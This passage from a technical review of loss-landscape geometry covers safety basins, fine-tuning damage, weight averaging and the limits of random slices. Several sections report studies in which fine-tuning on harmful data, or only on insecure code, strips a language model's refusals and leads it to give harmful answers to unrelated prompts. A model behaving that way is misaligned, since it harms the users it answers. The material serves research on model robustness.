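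| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score (%) | 88 | 89 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 45 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues describe a flat floor with a sudden edge, but the coding score had already lost 14 points before it collapsed.

The flat floor depends on how one scores the answers. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on answer probabilities, the curve was smooth, just as a loss surface can slope where the error surface is flat. They argue that the scoring doesn't explain everything, because perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a harmful request but worded their refusals differently, though they checked only one request.

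Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had a smooth curve with almost no flat floor, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. However, the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, without a correction such as filter normalization, so the comparison between model sizes is less reliable than the shape of any one curve.

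Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction of the same length. Every ability collapsed in every model at the smallest step they plotted along that direction. Random directions almost never come close to it, and they report with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. However, the noise level they give for that test is 0.01, ten times the range over which their raw safety scores stay constant.

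### Refusals along random and fine-tuning directions

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how the safety of four chat models changes as their weights move along random directions. They rescaled each direction layer by layer, a coarser form of filter normalization. They gave each perturbed model 80 harmful requests and counted how often it failed to refuse, identifying refusals by searching for typical phrases. In all four models, the refusal rate stayed about the same near the original weights and then dropped steeply. They call the flat region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) formally defined it as the set of points on a plane spanned by two random directions where the failure rate stays below a threshold.

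Peng and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion weights had a wider safety basin than its 7-billion-weight version. Because they rescaled their directions, this result supports the effect of model size that Chen and colleagues reported.

The unsafe results at the far ends of these slices can be misleading. Once the perturbation exceeded about 0.4 times the norm of the weights, the model wrote gibberish, which counts as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrases. At half the maximum distance in one direction, however, the model wrote fluently and no longer refused, so it can lose its safety behaviour before its fluency.

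General abilities behaved differently in this study. Scores on three subjects from a knowledge test declined gradually, and the best score sometimes occurred slightly away from the original weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring by likelihood instead of by generated answers.

Peng and colleagues plotted the plane through the weights of a chat model and two versions fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights out of the safety basin within a few epochs, but mixing safe examples into the same data kept the weights inside. Their conclusion that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin is nearly true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model refuses. The plot shows where the weights went but doesn't explain why one dataset moved them out.

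Peng and colleagues propose a score called VISAGE, which measures a model's basin before fine-tuning to predict how much fine-tuning will damage its safety. The score is the average refusal rate over random perturbations of up to half the length of the weights. LLaMA2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After both were fine-tuned on the same harmful data, LLaMA2 complied with harmful requests 1 to 4 percentage points less often than Vicuna, but both still complied with more than 85% of them. Such small differences between only two models are weak evidence that the score predicts the damage.

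Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B, each scaled up to the length of their random directions. The direction towards the developer's long-context version looked much like a random direction. The direction from one epoch of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had a narrower basin. Along the direction from training on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly, but the model kept its knowledge, mathematics and coding abilities.

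One experiment comes closer to testing behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Chen and colleagues took the gradient of the loss on that dataset and moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along it. Safety failed after a much smaller move than along the gradient for secure code, but general knowledge lasted for about the same distance in both directions. A narrow task can therefore push the weights in a direction where one unrelated behaviour is fragile and another is not. The experiment followed a single gradient from the original weights, whereas real fine-tuning changes direction as it goes.

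### Noise as a limit on fine-tuning damage

Chen and colleagues suggest that if random noise of a given length is harmless, fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance may be harmless too, when the fine-tuning data resemble the original training data. They reason that training meant to improve a model should do less damage than random noise. For a model with 7 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of 0.003 · √(7·10⁹) ≈ 251.

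One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.1 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and by 0.25 at 3·10⁻⁶. The developer's long-context version lies 152 away from the standard chat model. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but their list includes an exception, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lies 359 away from that starting model.

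They also prove a guarantee that holds in every direction. Let p(θ) be the average score of a model when noise with standard deviation σ is added to its weights. Then

p(θ1) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p(θ0)) − ‖θ1 − θ0‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.003 and p(θ0) = 0.9, a displacement of length 0.003 guarantees a score of 61%, and one of length 0.006 guarantees only 24%. The longer Alpaca displacement is about a thousand times σ, so the guaranteed score is practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning lies outside the useful range of the guarantee. It also applies to the model with noise added, not to θ1 itself.

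To test the link between noise and forgetting more directly, they pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on web text, using either the usual optimizer, AdamW, or a method they call GO. At each step, GO adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the weights without noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the loss on the pretraining text from 2.94 to 3.49 after AdamW and from 2.97 to 3.37 after GO, so the wider basin reduced forgetting by about a quarter.

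A shorter comparison included SAM and a form of dropout. The table gives the loss on the pretraining text. Going by the units Chen and colleagues report, the fine-tuning displacement in the last column is one hundredth the length of the noise.

| Pretraining method | Original weights | Random noise, σ = 0.02 | Fine-tuned on C4, another set of web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 |
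| SAM, small radius | 3.06 | 3.47 | 7.67 |
| SAM, large radius | 3.08 | 3.32 | 4.47 |
| Dropout, strong | 3.23 | 3.30 | 6.64 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 |

Fine-tuning did far more damage than noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far, so the damage from noise is not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning at a given distance. Flatness under noise is related to forgetting, but less strictly than Chen and colleagues claim. SAM with a small radius produced a flatter model than AdamW did, but that model forgot more. Strong dropout produced one of the flattest models but did little to prevent forgetting. These figures all measure forgetting, so they do not show that a flatter model applies its new skills better to unfamiliar prompts.

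### How sharpness changes during pretraining

Longer pretraining might make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after different amounts of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the model's performance becoming steadily more sensitive to any change in its weights, including changes from fine-tuning.

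Chen and colleagues saw the opposite trend in their GPT-2 model, whose basin kept widening during pretraining. They suggest that training past the point where the loss stops improving could make a model more robust. Their model was trained on about 160 tokens per weight, roughly eight times the commonly used Chinchilla budget, while OLMo-1B was trained on thousands. The two results could therefore describe different stages of training.

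Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, followed local geometry through the pretraining of models with 93 and 170 million weights. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were high just after the first step and then fell sharply, and slices of the loss landscape along a fixed random direction widened.

This early fall in curvature helps explain why training starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. For the loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so each step overshoots by more than the last if η is above 2/λ. That limit is 0.002 for a curvature of 1,000 and 0.02 for a curvature of 100. When Zhou and colleagues cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss jumped and then stalled. Later in training, the batch size mattered more: small batches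 led to wider regions and large batches to deeper ones.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found a third pattern by measuring the average rise in loss along 100 random directions in models with 60 to 350 million weights. With ordinary training, the loss surface around the weights was sharp at first, then flattened, then sharpened again. The 350-million-weight model was flattest at around 12,000 to 18,000 of its 60,000 steps. It had been trained on only about one Chinchilla budget of tokens, so the number of tokens per weight can't by itself explain why the studies disagree.

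The learning-rate schedule might affect how sharp the loss is around the final weights. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, training noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and less noise leads to deeper, narrower regions of the loss landscape. Lowering the learning rate late in a run should therefore make the loss around the weights sharper. Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant after the warm-up, which would have hidden this effect. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the connection between learning rates and overtraining.

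Measured sharpness also depends on the direction in which the weights are perturbed. Shivagunde and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that save memory by restricting the weights or updates to low rank. Ordinary training ended in a sharper region than these methods along random directions, but in a flatter one than most of them along the largest singular direction of the weight matrices. They also found loss barriers on the straight lines between models from different methods, and these barriers grew during training.

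Both 2026 studies measured sharpness using the loss on held-out text from the pretraining source, an in-distribution measure. Shivagunde and colleagues also tested their models on 11 tasks without fine-tuning, and found that validation loss combined with geometric and spectral measures predicted the task scores better than validation loss alone. Of the pretraining studies discussed here, only Springer and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned their models.

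### Averaging checkpoints for reasoning

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues applied weight averaging to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model scores answers and the language model, called the policy, learns to produce higher-scoring answers. Their method WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages those of several policies.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used interpolation to solve a problem with mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but its attempts also become more alike. This matters when a user can draw many answers and keep the best. If the model solves a problem with probability ρ per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

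Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

Suppose an early checkpoint solves each of two problems with probability 0.5. Its Pass@1 is 50% and its Pass@4 is 94%. A later checkpoint always solves the first problem but solves the second with probability 0.1. Average Pass@1 rises to 55%, while average Pass@4 falls to 67%. The later checkpoint usually repeats the same answer to a problem, so further attempts rarely help when that answer is wrong.

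Dang and colleagues adapted WiSE-FT to recover the lost variety.

1. Fine-tune the model for ten epochs, saving checkpoints.
2. Average the weights from the end of the first epoch with those of a later checkpoint, using equal coefficients.
3. Optionally, continue with reinforcement learning from the averaged weights.

This approach starts from an early fine-tuned checkpoint instead of θ0, which may avoid the harm that interpolation did to PaliGemma. The two checkpoints also share the first epoch of fine-tuning, so a barrier between them should be less likely than between the separate BERT runs that fell into clusters.

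They tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, after fine-tuning on rephrased questions from the same benchmarks. The averaged models had higher Pass@1 and Pass@k than the later checkpoint. For Gemma on MATH, the averaged model did 5 to 7% better than the final checkpoint when the answer was chosen from many attempts by majority vote or with a reward model. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also increased variety but made the average attempt worse, as did stopping training early.

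The gain carried over to reinforcement learning, where starting from the averaged weights gave a higher Pass@1 with less data than starting from either the early or the final checkpoint. A simplified model in which several strategies earn the same reward explains why the starting point matters. Standard methods eventually settle on one strategy. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents this, but it only preserves the original proportions among the good strategies, so it can't restore variety that fine-tuning has already removed.

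These are ID results, because the training and test questions come from the same benchmarks. To test OOD performance, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 questions from mathematics, science and coding, then evaluated it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Averaging the weights from epoch 3 with the final weights from epoch 5 again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k. The shift is mild, since the training data also contained mathematics. Fine-tuning also had not lowered Pass@k on these problems before averaging. They chose epoch 3 because gains in Pass@k began to slow there, so the test problems may have influenced the choice.

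## What a low-dimensional slice cannot show

A slice of a loss surface shows the measured loss at chosen points on a line or plane. Researchers often use slices to judge other things, such as how sharply the loss curves in other directions, how good the trained model is, or how it will perform on other data. These inferences can fail even when every value on the plot is correct. The weight space of a model with a million weights has a million perpendicular directions, and a plane covers only two.

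### Random planes show average curvature

Suppose a model's weights are at a point where the slope of the loss is zero. Let H be the Hessian there, with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N, where N is the number of weights. Along a direction u of length 1, the curvature of the loss is

uᵀHu = λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ_N u_N²,

where u_i is the component of u along the i-th eigenvector. The squared components add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/N. The expected curvature is therefore

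E[uᵀHu] = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)/N = trace(H)/N.

Böttcher and Wheeler derived the matching result for random planes, where the expected curvature is the same along both axes. They used direction vectors of length about √N instead of 1, so their formula gives trace(H) instead of trace(H)/N.

A few extreme eigenvalues hardly affect this average. Suppose a model has a million weights, with ten eigenvalues equal to 1,000 and the other 999,990 equal to 0.01, so the average is 0.02. A step of 0.1 along one of the ten sharp eigenvectors raises the loss by 5, while the same step in a typical random direction raises it by 0.0001.

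A random plane can also miss negative eigenvalues. If 1,000 of a million eigenvalues are −1 and the rest are 0.01, the average is 0.009. The point is a saddle, because the loss falls in 1,000 perpendicular directions, but a random plane through it shows a shallow bowl. Choosing another random plane doesn't help, because the curvature along a random direction typically differs from 0.009 by only about 0.00005.

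Li and colleagues had already described the curvatures on such a plot as weighted averages of the curvatures of the full surface. Böttcher and Wheeler dispute this description, but for directions of length 1 the formula above is exactly such an average. In practice, a random direction is a problem because it gives every eigenvalue the same expected weight, however important that eigenvalue is. Filter normalization only changes the weighting. If filter j has n_j parameters and length ‖θ_j‖, and H_j is its part of the Hessian, the expected curvature becomes the sum over all filters of ‖θ_j‖² trace(H_j)/n_j. Longer filters then count for more, but the plot still averages over the directions within each filter.

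Böttcher and Wheeler tested how often random planes reveal a saddle. In their first test function, the loss curved upwards and downwards equally strongly in equal numbers of directions, and about three quarters of random planes showed a saddle. In another function, with 1,000 directions of upward curvature and 800 of downward curvature, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed one.

It also matters how one averages several plots. For the balanced saddle, averaging the Hessians of many random planes gives zero, which suggests a flat surface. Averaging the planes' larger curvatures and their smaller curvatures separately gives one positive and one negative number, which correctly suggests a saddle. A surface that looks flat on random planes may therefore have strong curvatures of opposite sign that cancel out.

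A random plane can also make a saddle look like a minimum in trained image classifiers. For DenseNet-121, the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues were 1,937.5 and −109.1, so the trained weights were at a saddle. On random planes, however, the loss rose in every direction from a point very close to those weights, for both training and test images. The 56-layer ResNet also appeared to be at a minimum, although its Hessian had a negative eigenvalue. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness on a random plane to judge how well a model generalizes.

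Random planes also make a surface look rounder than it is. In the example with ten sharp directions, the largest eigenvalue is 100,000 times the smallest. On a typical random plane, the two curvatures would be about 0.024 and 0.016, so the contours would be nearly circular. They would not show the full surface's mix of very steep and very flat directions, which can make training slow or unstable.

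Random slices are equally unlikely to reveal other minima, because a random plane through one minimum is almost perpendicular to the direction of any other. We should therefore expect a plot to show a single bowl, however many minima the surface has.

Random slices are useful for measuring average curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted a parabola to the loss along short random lines and averaged the curvatures to estimate the trace of the Hessian H. On their test functions, the estimates approached the true values about as quickly as Hutchinson's method, which averages zᵀHz over random vectors z. Their approach needs only loss evaluations, whereas Hutchinson's method needs Hessian-vector products.

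### A smooth line does not mean a better model

Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss often falls smoothly along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights, and concluded that such networks are easy to train. Vlaar and Frankle tested whether the shape of the loss along this line is also related to the trained network's accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed one part of the training procedure at a time. They use "barrier" for any stretch of the line where the loss rises, a looser definition than the one based on the straight line between the endpoint losses.

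With the usual settings, the test loss stayed near the level of random guessing along most of the line and dropped only near the trained weights. The network's accuracy was 92.2%. The table shows what happened when the training changed.

| Change | Loss from starting to trained weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from ImageNet weights | falls steadily | higher |
| Train on fewer images | falls steadily | lower |
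| Remove batch normalization | falls steadily | lower |
| Use little or no weight decay | falls steadily or has a barrier, depending on the seed | lower |
| Use more weight decay | flat, then drops | lower |

A steady fall can therefore occur with either better or worse accuracy. The first row is the closest to fine-tuning, but training on fewer images also produces a smooth line, so the smooth line in that row isn't evidence that pretraining helped.

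Moving the whole network along one line can hide differences between its parts. Vlaar and Frankle also moved one block of layers at a time from its starting to its trained weights, keeping the rest of the network at its trained weights. Only some blocks had barriers. When they cut the initial learning rate tenfold in those blocks, the barriers disappeared, but accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.1%. The same cut in the other blocks lowered accuracy only to 91.8%. The high learning rate evidently mattered most in the blocks with barriers.

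A point with high loss can be a good place to start training. For networks trained without weight decay, Vlaar and Frankle restarted training from the weights at the top of a loss barrier and reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 90.0% from random weights. Starting just before or just after the peak worked about as well.

### Distance and steady decrease

Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, studied when the training loss does not fall steadily along this line. They measured the largest rise in loss from any position on the line to any later one. If the losses are 2.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, for example, the largest rise is 0.3, from 1.2 to 1.5.

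The main causes of a rise in loss were high learning rates, batch normalization and adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight. The table gives the share of classifiers, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, whose loss rose somewhere on the line. It includes only networks that reached a training loss below 0.1. No network trained with Adam but without batch normalization reached that level at the two highest learning rates shown.

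| Learning rate | SGD | SGD, batch normalization | Adam | Adam, batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | – | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 83% | – | 100% |

Some cells contain only four networks, so small differences between cells mean little. Whether a rise appeared also depended on the starting weights. Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batch normalization, 54% had a rise with the usual starting weights, but none did when each block began by passing its input through unchanged.

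Lucas and colleagues found that networks that ended close to their starting weights always had a steadily falling loss, while those that moved far were more likely to have a rise. One reason is that the loss near a minimum is roughly quadratic, so it falls steadily all the way to the minimum.

They also prove a result about the network's outputs. As α goes from 0 to 1, the class scores for one image trace a curve. If this curve turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the squared distance between the current and final scores falls throughout. Scores that move in a straight line always meet this condition. The theorem covers one image at a time, and the loss can also fall steadily when the condition fails.

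Vlaar and Frankle found a counterexample to the link with distance. They trained networks at three fixed learning rates and measured how far each network's weights moved from their starting values, relative to the norm of the starting weights.

| Learning rate | Relative distance | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | falls steadily | lower |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | does not fall steadily | highest |
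| 0.1 | 1.03 | falls steadily | lower |

If distance alone determined the shape of the loss along a line, the network that moved farthest should have been the least likely to have a steadily falling loss. The two studies can both be right, because Lucas and colleagues report a tendency across many networks, which allows exceptions. Distance therefore does not reliably predict that shape for a particular line.

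Lucas and colleagues found no clear relation between generalization and whether loss falls steadily along the line from the starting weights to the trained weights. They also drew lines to the same trained network from unrelated random weights, and loss followed much the same curve as on the line from the actual starting point. Loss can therefore fall smoothly along a line to a trained network even if training didn't start at the other end. In one group of ten classifiers, there were no barriers between the starting and trained weights, but there were barriers between the trained networks. So a smooth fall from the starting weights doesn't show that two trained networks can be averaged.

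### How biases create a plateau

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* traces the long flat stretches on many of these lines partly to biases, the constants that a network adds to its class scores regardless of the input. In an r-layer network whose weights start near zero and whose output biases start at exactly zero, each layer has about α times its trained weights at position α on the line. The image-dependent part of the class scores passes through all r layers, so it is multiplied by α^r, while the output biases are added only once and are multiplied by just α.

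Suppose the trained weights give a photograph of a cat 5 more points for "cat" than for "dog", while the bias for "dog" is 0.1 higher than the bias for "cat". At position α, the lead of "cat" is

5α^r − 0.1α,

which is positive only if α^(r−1) > 0.02. A network with 4 layers classifies the photograph correctly from α = 0.27, while one with 10 layers needs α = 0.65. If "dog" has the largest bias of ten classes, the deeper network may label almost every image "dog" until then. With equal numbers of images in each class, its error stays at 90% for more than half of the line.

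Biases can differ between classes even when the classes have equal numbers of images, because networks learn some classes earlier than others. In the paper's simplified model, the class learned last gets the largest bias. Experiments with two and three classes of digits fitted this prediction, but in some other cases the order of the biases didn't exactly match the order of learning.

Networks trained without biases had a much shorter error plateau or none at all. In another experiment, the researchers kept the networks at both ends the same and changed only the interpolation, multiplying each trained bias in layer h by α^h instead of α. This shortened the error plateau considerably. The loss plateau remained, because the image-dependent part of the scores still shrinks by α^r.

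This explanation requires the starting weights to be close to zero, so it doesn't apply directly to a line between pretrained weights θ0 and fine-tuned weights θ1. But it shows that the shape of a slice can depend on how one interpolates as well as on the models at its ends.

The same paper uses two functions to show that the shape of the loss along a line does not determine how hard the loss is to minimize. Minimizing the first function is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Yet from suitable starting points, the loss falls steadily along the straight line to the minimum. The second function is easy to minimize but has a line along which the loss rises before it falls.

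### Connected pairs with a high loss in the middle

Three models can be connected pair by pair and still have a higher loss in the middle of the triangle between them. The effect was mild in the BERT models of Juneja and colleagues, but in principle it can be much stronger. Suppose the model aθ1 + bθ2 + cθ3 has a loss of 27abc, where a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 1. On every side of the triangle one coefficient is zero, so the loss is zero and no pair has a barrier. At the centre, all three coefficients are one third and the loss is 1.

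Pairwise checks miss more of the region as the number of models grows. Eight models have 28 lines between them, but their weighted averages generally form a seven-dimensional set. Finding out whether a particular soup works requires evaluating it, as the greedy method of Wortsman and colleagues does.

### Identical ID slices with different OOD losses

Even a complete map of the ID loss surface may not determine OOD performance. In the two-weight model used earlier to compare displacements, w₁ responds to an object and w₂ to its usual background. The ID loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and the OOD loss is w₂². Suppose fine-tuning from θ0 = (0, 0) ends at θ1 = (0.9, 0.1) in one run and at θ2 = (0.1, 0.9) in another.

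| Measurement | θ1 = (0.9, 0.1) | θ2 = (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ID loss | 0 | 0 |
| ID loss on the line from θ0 | (1 − α)² | (1 − α)² |
| ID loss after a change (δ₁, δ₂) in the weights | (δ₁ + δ₂)² | (δ₁ + δ₂)² |
| Distance from θ0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| OOD loss | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The ID loss is also zero everywhere on the line between the two models, so they share a basin on the ID data. Any slice of the ID loss around θ1 is identical to the same slice around θ2, and the two models have the same sharpness and Hessian eigenvalues. Detecting that θ2 relies on the background requires data in which the object and the background appear separately.

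Real networks rarely match this closely, but fine-tuned CLIP models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can still differ widely under shift.

### A plane used as evidence for a shared basin

*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a plot can appear to support a claim about the full weight space. The paper merges CLIP models fine-tuned on eight tasks, including recognizing traffic signs and textures. Its derivation assumes that on each task's loss surface, all the fine-tuned models lie in a single region where the loss changes little.

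To support this assumption, Lu and colleagues plotted the loss for four of the tasks with CLIP ViT-B/16. They used principal component analysis to choose a plane through the mean of the fine-tuned models. Eight models generally span seven dimensions, so the plane leaves out five of those dimensions, and the models may lie some distance from it. They report a low-loss region around the fine-tuned model in each plot, but also high-loss barriers between the minima for different tasks. They consider this consistent with their assumption, although such barriers are hard to reconcile with one shared low-loss region.

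The accuracy results are a more direct test because they include the mean of the eight models, which lies at the centre of the plotted plane. With ViT-B/16, the mean averaged 71.0% accuracy over the eight tasks, compared with 92.9% for the separate fine-tuned models. On traffic signs, the mean reached 59.9% and the fine-tuned model 99.2%. The mean therefore lies well outside the region where the traffic-sign model keeps its performance. Curved paths could still connect the models, but the method approximates those paths with straight lines.

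The merging method gives more influence to a model's displacement in directions where that model's loss is sharply curved. It reached 87.0% on the same eight tasks, compared with 86.5% for the strongest competing method. These scores are evidence that the method works despite these problems, but they don't establish that the models share a basin.

### What a slice can establish

A slice gives the loss or error at the points evaluated, on the dataset used. Those values can disprove a claim. One point of high loss on the line between two models shows that they aren't linearly connected on those data, and one direction in which the loss falls shows that the weights aren't at a minimum.

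Proving that a line has no barrier is harder, because the loss could rise between grid points. If neighbouring points are a distance s apart and the curvature along the line never exceeds h in magnitude, the loss between them can exceed the linear interpolation of their losses by at most hs²/8. For example, if two models are 3 apart and h is 100, this limit is about 0.28 with 21 evenly spaced points (s = 0.15) and about 0.01 with 101 points (s = 0.03). In practice h is usually unknown, so repeating the measurement on a finer grid is a sensible check.

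A line plot covers every model that a choice of α in WiSE-FT can produce, since they all lie on the line between θ0 and θ1. The plot still has to include the right data, because the best α varies by dataset.

### Checks beyond a single slice

Sampling more random directions improves an estimate of average curvature but is a poor way to find a rare sharp direction. With a million weights, the chance that the cosine between a random direction and a given eigenvector exceeds 0.01 in magnitude is about 10⁻²³. Finding such directions requires a gradient-based search, such as the Lanczos algorithm.

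The Hessian's extreme eigenvalues and the average curvature together describe the loss surface much better than either does alone. In the example with ten sharp directions, the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 and the average is 0.02, so the sharpness is confined to a small share of the directions. But eigenvalues describe the loss only near the model's weights and can't reveal a barrier farther away.

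An adversarial search can explore outside the slice by changing the weights to increase the loss, within a chosen distance, and recording the highest loss it finds. This loss is a lower bound on the worst case, because the true maximum may be higher. The worst case can also be much worse than anything fine-tuning would cause, so it is useful to also test the directions in which real fine-tuning runs move the weights.

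Lu and colleagues similarly measure curvature within a space built from the displacements of their fine-tuned models, with 256 directions per layer in their main setting. From these curvatures they calculate how much curvature-based merging should improve on plain averaging within the same space. For a given model size, this predicted benefit grew as they included more directions, but across model sizes it predicted accuracy poorly. ViT-L/14 had the largest predicted benefit but the smallest actual gain, 0.06 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for ViT-B/32. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger model had little room left to improve.

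Topological analysis, such as the tree diagrams of the *Landscaper* package, can find connections between low-loss regions that a contour map misses. If the sampling is fine enough, a low-loss path found within the sampled space also exists in the full weight space. But two regions that look separate in the sample may be connected through directions outside the sampled space.

One can also estimate the volume of the region around a model where the loss stays below a threshold. If every point in the region can be reached from the model along a straight line inside it, and r(u) is the distance to its edge in direction u, then

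volume = V_N · E[r(u)^N],

where V_N is the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the average is over random directions.

The power N makes this average very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which the edge is just 0.01% farther away contributes about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, times as much. A few directions in which the edge is exceptionally far away can therefore account for almost all of the volume, and an estimate from ordinary random directions will usually be far too low. Sampling flat directions more often, and correcting for the resulting bias, can reduce this error. The definition of the region must also limit the size of the weights, because in ReLU networks the region can otherwise extend indefinitely.
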